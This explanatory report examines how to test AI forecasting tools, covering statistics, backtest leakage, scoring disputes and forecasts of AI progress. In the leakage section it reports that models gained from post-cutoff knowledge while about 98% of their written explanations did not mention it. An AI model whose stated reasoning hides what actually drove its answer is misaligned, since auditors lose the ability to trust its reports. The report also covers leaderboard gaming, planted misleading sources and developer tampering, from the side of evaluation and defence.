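Even with 460 questions, a test will miss a real advantage about half the time, because luck will push the observed gain below the threshold. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) require an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, though with a slightly looser threshold of 1.645 standard errors. By their standard, the comparison between 1% and 5% needs about 730 questions.

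In their own calculation, a forecaster tries to beat a market price on events with even odds and typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes 348 forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392, because halving the advantage quadruples the number of forecasts needed. They also simulated a contest with about 350 forecasts per entrant. Three simulated forecasters who knew more than the market beat it by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant.

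Showing that low forecasts are too low takes far fewer questions than showing that one tool is worse than another. The two tools in the disaster example tie when 3% of the disasters happen, so proving the second one worse requires showing that the true rate is above 3%. Showing that its 1% forecasts are too low only requires evidence of a rate above 1%. Four or more disasters in 100 questions would happen less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 1%, but 74% of the time if it were 5%.

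In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) found a failure of this kind with only a few dozen forecasts. He gave five leading models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five, gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging 5.4%. About two of them should have happened, but seven did. The models had only each question and its rules, so a finished tool with web search might do better. Still, anyone who relies on a tool's low forecasts should ask its maker how many events it has rated this unlikely and how many of them happened.

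Mistakes in resolving questions also matter more for rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search service resolved questions automatically. If such a service wrongly recorded a disaster in 4% of the cases where none happened, a true disaster rate of 1% would look like about 5%.

An average score can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the rest averages 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others, and averages about 0.10. The second would rank higher, although the first would be far more useful for anticipating disasters.

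### Related questions and lucky winners

The numbers so far are valid only if the questions are independent. If the results on any two questions have correlation r, then n questions carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the 456 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that above 20.

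Answers to different questions about technology often depend on the same cause. For example, whether ten companies will each sell a new kind of battery by 2030 may depend on one problem in chemistry. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts explain the repeated underestimates of AI progress as one big error that affected forecasts on many questions.

An entrant can exploit such links to win. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of many policies has an 80% chance if one candidate wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and gives every policy 80%. The gambler's expected score is 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 otherwise, an average of 0.34. That average is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. A developer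 who enters two bots with opposite bets is almost certain to beat the honest forecaster with one of them.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he deliberately chose answers that maximised his chance of winning. They don't know whether AI systems do the same. A leaderboard would favour this strategy even if no developer intended it, because a system whose forecasts happened to be skewed towards the actual outcomes would rank above calibrated ones.

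Luck has a similar effect when many systems compete. The best of 100 equally skilled entrants will finish, on average, 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which is well above the usual threshold for a significant result. FutureEval guards against this by choosing its ten best bots on a separate set of questions. Buyers should likewise judge a top-ranked tool mostly by its results on questions it answered after that ranking.

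### What trading profits measure

A founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. But Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million accounts on Polymarket, a rival exchange. If that many people each gambled $35 on reaching $2 million, about 28 could succeed by luck alone.

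Few people gamble like that, and luck is an unlikely explanation if the AI made its money from hundreds of small bets. To judge whether it was luck, an outsider would need the complete list of bets, including those from any accounts that lost money. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Preseen's record elsewhere is mixed. Its bot was 40th partway through the summer Metaculus Cup, but it beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest.

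A trader can also profit with a less accurate forecast than the market's. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the event's true chance is 70%. A trader who thinks the chance is 90% will buy and earn 10 cents per contract on average, even though that estimate is off by 20 points and the market's by only 10. Any estimate above 60% would have led the trader to buy and earn the same average profit per contract.

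Speed and scale also help traders make money. On Polymarket, 0.1% of accounts took 67% of the profits, according to Mint. Some professionals make tens of thousands of trades a day, and one statistician on Kalshi adjusts his offers 30 times a second. A large profit can also come from very few judgements. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* describes a human trader, Edwin Dorsey, who made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026. Almost half came from one contract, on whether Jensen Huang would return to the chipmaker Nvidia.

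Traders can also choose their questions. FutureSearch's *The Opportunity* explains that the company's trading system skips markets that insiders probably understand better, markets that resolve within ten days, and markets priced below 3% or above 97%. These rules are sensible for making money, but they exclude the rare events for which a forecasting record would be most valuable. A government worried about a new weapon also can't skip a question just because insiders know more about it.

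Losses can mislead in the same way. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. The difference between the exchanges probably reflects trading conditions more than the models' forecasts.

### Backtests and leakage

Developers can't wait for live questions to resolve every time they change a tool. Testing a new search method might take several hundred resolved questions, and by then a better language model would be available. They therefore rely on backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. A backtest can give an answer the same day, but it is vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system.

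Leakage can come from a model's training data. AI companies publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge as guidance for users, but some of that knowledge may be more recent. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They couldn't be sure that this was leakage, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model might have guessed.

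Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date was only a partial remedy in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before any model's cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. The models did much better on the older questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage.

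The models' forecasts benefited from information that appeared after the permitted date, but about 98% of their written explanations didn't refer to any. Models trained to reason at length referred to later information least often, yet gained a larger advantage from it, 0.086 in Brier score compared with 0.064 for the other models. An auditor who reads only a tool's reasoning could therefore miss the leakage.

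The older questions might have been easier, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. The 0.068 difference on the 2024 questions is four times the gap that ForecastBench found between the best AI systems and superforecasters in January 2026, so leakage could easily make a worse tool look like the best one.

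Memory helps most with famous events. The instruction to forget removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, many of them obscure, without telling them to forget anything. The models scored no better on the older half than on the newer half. But prominent events were harder than obscure ones only when the models could not have memorised the outcome.

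A model may also have memorized outcomes without any measurable effect on its forecasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used one central bank's documents to show that larger open models have memorized economic outcomes and can recall them from a date alone. That memory gave no detectable advantage in a test of real-time economic estimates, but the test had too few data points to rule one out.

Web search is a second source of leakage. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear next to current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October, and found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize. Even when the dates are correct, the ranking of results can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the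 period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the pandemic made people more interested in those pages and the search engine ranked them higher.

The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and at least 10% in another.

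For technology, the flaw usually works in the other direction. Among questions that ask whether something will be invented by 2040, the only ones resolved by 2026 are those where the invention has arrived or become impossible. A tool could appear very accurate in such a backtest by predicting that everything will come early. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this, but it rules out most long-range questions written in the past few years.

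In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues published *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, which announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, soon raised doubts about the model's knowledge cutoff. In the same quarter, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots on live questions.

Developers can make a backtest much less prone to leakage by using only events from after the model's release and a fixed archive of reliably dated articles. This leaves few questions for the newest models, the ones people most want to test. Some leakage may be tolerable when a developer is choosing between two designs, since both might benefit equally. But a more thorough search method will also find more leaked answers, so the design that does better in a backtest still needs to be tested on live questions.

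### Models that have read only old text

A live test of forty-year forecasts would take too long to help today's users. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment that would avoid the wait by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them. Training a model only on old text comes close to this experiment.

Several groups have built such models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1913. The ChronoGPT models, built to keep hindsight out of forecasts, have a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Reading or Remembering?* used ChronoGPT for comparison because it had not been trained on later events.

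A model trained on old texts may still pick up modern information. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern preface or footnote in a scanned book could reveal an outcome the model is supposed to predict.

The models are also small. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and TypewriterLM about 7 billion, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the surviving text from before 1913 limits how much a larger one could learn. If a model trained on that text failed to foresee nuclear weapons, its size might be the reason. Success would be more informative, provided that the people writing the questions didn't know the answers. Asking the model whether an atomic bomb will exist by 1950 gives it a hint that such a bomb is worth considering. Fairer questions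 would come from the newspapers and engineers of 1913, including their many failed predictions.

Forecasts can be scored against only one course of history. Two world wars affected almost everything that a model trained on data up to 1913 could forecast for 1950, so a thousand questions might provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Testing models with many different training cutoffs would help, particularly if the forecasts covered quiet periods as well as violent ones.

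The closest evidence from human forecasters is Tetlock and colleagues' study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls it the lone bright spot in research on long-term forecasting but notes that it concerns people, not AI. Tetlock's forecasters couldn't have known the outcomes, but one set of results took 25 years. A model with an early training cutoff could answer the same questions in an afternoon, though it would be hard to be sure that its training data didn't include the outcomes.

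### Checks that need no outcome

A forecaster's probabilities must be consistent with each other, and anyone can check this before any question resolves. For example, the chance of an invention by 2035 can't be lower than the chance of the same invention by 2032, and the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one.

Checks like these can prove that a forecast contains an avoidable error. Suppose a tool, asked separately, gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. Changing the answers to 60% and 40% would improve the combined Brier score by 0.02 whether or not the event happens.

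The same method works for the strategic consequences of a technology. In the example of sensors that could track submarines, suppose a tool gives a 30% chance that they will work by 2032. It gives a 60% chance that a rival will build more land-based missiles if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. Its overall forecast for the missiles should then be:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

If the tool answers 50% when someone asks directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. The check can't identify which one.

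A tool can pass every consistency check and still forecast badly. For example, a tool that assumed scientific progress would stop next year could give perfectly consistent forecasts until 2100, because they would all describe the same imagined future. Consistency checks are therefore better for rejecting bad tools than for confirming good ones, and they are most useful for long-range questions, where no record of outcomes exists yet.

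### What rival parties would need

A company choosing a tool for itself can accept some doubt about the tool's record. If two governments want to rely on the same tool, each also has to consider that the other, or the developer, might cheat.

The parties would first need to know that the tool they are using is the same one that produced the good record. A newer model isn't always better. Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 on events after its training, by 0.009. A change to the search service or to the final correction of probabilities could also alter a tool's forecasts without changing its name. Keeping every part of the tool fixed would keep its past results applicable, but the model's knowledge would become outdated. The parties could instead run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions, and switch only once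 the new version had built its own record.

Developers would also have to record their forecasts before the outcome is known. In Foresight Arena, an entrant combines its forecasts with a secret number and publishes a code computed from both. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the forecasts haven't changed. Governments could use the same method to record a sensitive forecast without disclosing it immediately.

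This doesn't stop a developer from entering a hundred times under different names and advertising only the luckiest entry, so the parties would need a count of every entry, including those whose forecasts the developer never revealed. Foresight Arena also scores entrants automatically from public records, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But it takes its outcomes from Polymarket, which Paleka and colleagues note has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, so rivals would have to agree in advance on who settles a disputed outcome.

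A long, honest record offers almost no protection against a developer who alters one crucial answer. Suppose a tool estimates a 30% chance that a new weapon will work, and the developer changes the figure to 10%. The change adds an expected penalty of 0.04 on that question, but only 0.00008 to the average over a record of 500 questions, which is too small to notice. Yet if both governments believed the false figure, they might agree to a settlement that one of them would otherwise have rejected.

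Outsiders could also plant misleading material where the tool is likely to find it. The tools already rely on false information even when nobody is trying to mislead them, as the mistaken ceasefire report in Levy's example shows. Many more people would have a reason to mislead a tool if two governments had agreed to rely on its forecast than if it were entered in an ordinary contest, so good contest results may overstate how reliable it would be.

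An independent operator could make both kinds of manipulation harder. It would hold a fixed copy of the tool, record every page the tool read, and repeat the forecast without any single source that had a large effect. It could ask the same question in many forms, including some with the two countries' roles reversed, and look for differences between the answers that the evidence doesn't justify. The developer would not learn which questions mattered or who had asked them.

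Each government could then rerun the forecast on its own computers and compare the results, but only if the developer hands over the whole tool, including the language model. Many tools run on models that AI companies keep on their own servers, in which case both governments would have to trust the company as well as the operator.

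## Scored forecasts about new technology

Enough time has passed to check some forecasts about new technology against what happened. People made nearly all of these, because language models that forecast well are so recent that few of their forecasts about technology have resolved. FutureSearch's forecast of a 7% chance of halving colds, for example, won't resolve until 2040. The human record is still relevant to AI forecasting tools, because they learn from human writing and often follow the methods of superforecasters.

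### A tournament from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, partly to see whether they could persuade one another. Thirty-eight of the questions had known outcomes by 2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

Four questions concerned AI. Three were about its results on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

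| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.835, which is only slightly better.

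Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where progress was slower than they expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Correcting for the AI results by assuming that all new technology arrives earlier than forecast would have made the climate forecasts worse.

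Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple computer rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that never happened or about quantities that change slowly.

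The tournament also allows a small test of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's idea that a general track record could justify trust on harder questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long-term dangers, so their records did not help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists. However, 38 questions measure skill only roughly, which alone could hide a modest correlation.

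### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts about AI have also mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

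Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. Others come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published by the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
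| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
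| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores missed by the widest margins, even though he expected faster progress than most of the panel. He forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, which meant a climb from 32% over about four years. The score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

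Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but events overall have moved only 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Forecasters therefore often underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve, but less often how fast the consequences would follow.

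Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and did not calculate Brier scores, so his ranking of the groups is a judgement. A different choice of forecasts can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most publicized predictions, five of which had resolved by August. The prediction of the olympiad gold came true, but the other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme, so the panel's answers are better evidence of what careful forecasters believed.

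AI forecasting tools have improved faster than expected. In February 2026, according to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster on the panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Five months later, the best systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score, although the superforecasters still ranked first and the question has not strictly resolved.

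### The Millennium Problems

The clearest test of AI forecasting tools comes from mathematics. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast.

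On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a group of the company's AI agents found a case in which they do. OpenAI checked the work in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported four further checks that found no errors.

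The tools did no better than people here, but even with a well-calibrated forecaster, one in 20 events rated at 5% should happen. Suppose someone started with even odds that the forecasters were calibrated on AI breakthroughs or that events they rated at 5% happened 30% of the time. Seeing one such event happen would shift the odds to six to one in favour of the second view. But people remember this question because the forecast failed, so those odds overstate the evidence. A fair test would count every AI breakthrough that the tools rated at about 5%, including those that didn't happen.

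Other forecasts of the same achievement ranged widely. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance of yes on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). That figure conflicts less with the 5% forecast than it seems to, since the question was whether AI or a person would solve the next problem first.

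The wording of a question can decide whether these proofs count. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. That condition was met about 14 years before 2040. But Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

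Neither proof clearly meets that stricter test. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he had pointed the project towards a promising approach. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay institute hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge, and that its president told the BBC the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". Two tools with the same expectations about AI and mathematics could have received opposite scores because their questions were worded differently.

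### Why the forecasts were too slow

Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see all these misses as one big error about the speed of AI progress. If they are right, there may be nothing more to explain, and forecasts might be accurate again from now on.

That defence only partly works for the 2022 tournament. If its four AI outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes were certainly related, but however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Correlation can therefore make the superforecasters' result look much less bad, but not normal.

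The mistakes are also poorly described as a single error, because forecasters repeated them after seeing the earlier results and having a chance to adjust. Their forecasts were too slow in 2022, in the summer of 2025, in the spring of 2026 and again that summer. Four misses in the same direction could still be bad luck, especially when writers pick out the misses.

A second explanation is the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly. Sempere explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* how contests could teach people to rely on this method too much. Until a rare event happens, forecasters who gave it almost no chance have the best records, so a ranking based on ordinary years will favour those who expect little change.

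The tournament results fit this explanation fairly well. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This caution made them less accurate than the experts on AI, where they gave lower probabilities to all four outcomes, but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

Giving up base rates would create other problems. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu's review of past futurists, which found that people who explained everything with a few big ideas generally forecast poorly, whether or not the ideas were correct. The big idea that would have worked for AI was scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power, but nobody could have known this from the general record of big ideas.

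Todd explains his own mistakes more specifically. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and adds two points each year will forecast 10% three years later. If the score keeps doubling each year, it will be 32%.

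The expert panel seems to have made a related mistake in the spring of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI could then complete software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this limit to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030, so the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years after December 2026.

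The experts may have allowed for a chance that progress would stall, and the two medians could come from different people. Even so, the answers imply a sharp slowdown just after the period that recent data could partly predict. Before the survey closed, METR, the nonprofit that runs the measurements, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

AI forecasting tools may have inherited the same habits. For example, Metaculus instructs its simple bots to favour the status quo. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether a tool could be told to assume the views of people who expect very rapid AI progress. The researchers replied that the tool just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what those views imply.

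### Trend models and the dates 2027 and 2050

Trend models make their assumptions explicit, so it is easier to see which one failed. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board. She then calculated when developers would be able to afford that much. If they need R times as much effective computation as they have today, and the amount grows by a factor g each year, the wait is:

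years = ln(R)/ln(g)

"Effective" means adjusted for better methods that let developers do more with the same hardware. If R is ten billion, threefold growth each year gives a wait of 21 years, while fivefold growth gives 14. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore move the date by about seven years, even if the rest of the model is right.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra was right about the importance of computation but that her forecast of AGI in the 2050s was probably about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Nobody can score either date yet, and the judgement that they are too late rests on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

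The AI Futures Project's model has changed quickly. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

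In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would prefer, working without human researchers, to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

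The group used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The earliest median, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match the new speed-up. This relies on the part of the model that had seemed least likely three months earlier, and Lifland and colleagues haven't determined why the rest was wrong.

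Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted key findings that it considered proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people are now making changes they should have made months ago. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

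The expert panel's dates look as if they came from a different world, even though it answered only six months earlier:

| | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
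| Forecast | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median date 2050 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does. The panel's dates all assume arrival this century, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 with the assumption, or roughly 20% without it. The overall chance would not pass 50% until between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures Project's milestone is also harder to reach than the panel's in most respects, so the two forecasts disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

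Part of the gap may exist because the panel answered the surveys before the two Millennium Problem proofs and METR's report. A new survey would show how much of the gap is due to this timing.

The first serious score will come at the start of 2028, and one outcome would separate the forecasts much more than the other. Suppose the panel's answers imply a 2% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, and the AI Futures Project's imply 50%. If such AI arrives by then, the project will have given the outcome 25 times the probability the panel did. If it doesn't, the panel will have given the outcome only about twice the probability the project did. That second result would be fairly weak evidence for arrival in 2050, though it would count heavily against anyone who had been certain of 2027.

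Both sides also need someone to decide whether the milestone has arrived. The panel's question will resolve when more than half of the panel's members agree that AGI exists. Outsiders can check this, but it may happen late if experts are slow to change their minds. Whether a superhuman AI researcher exists depends on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its people or its AI. Companies won't face that choice, and most of the evidence about what they would do is inside the companies. A deliberate slowdown would void the forecast.

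Smaller questions could distinguish between the two views sooner. One is when AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The panel's median expert said 2030, but current trends point to a much earlier date. The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

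### Predicting the results of research

Forecasts of research results can be tested much sooner, because laboratories settle thousands of small questions about new technology every month. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better on a set of tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a program for finding relevant papers from before a cutoff date. The model chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

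Models without this training scored around 50%, which the paper describes as no better than guessing. This slightly understates their performance, because the test presented every pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

The comparison with people is less certain than the main result. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right and the majority vote of five experts on each topic got 22, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce. Counting only the best expert on each topic gives 27, but the researchers picked those experts after seeing the answers. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%, measured on only 35 projects, so some of its success on published papers may not carry over.

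*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for the task could match or beat leading general-purpose ones. It covered only language processing, while Wen and colleagues also drew on papers about computer vision and robotics.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked AI models to predict the size of an effect, which isn't needed to choose the better of two ideas. AI models proposed changes to eight machine-learning programs, and five leading models predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. The researchers then ran the experiments, and 269 gave usable results.

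The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). R² was 0.94 on the task of classifying abusive comments, but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. A laboratory that ran only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

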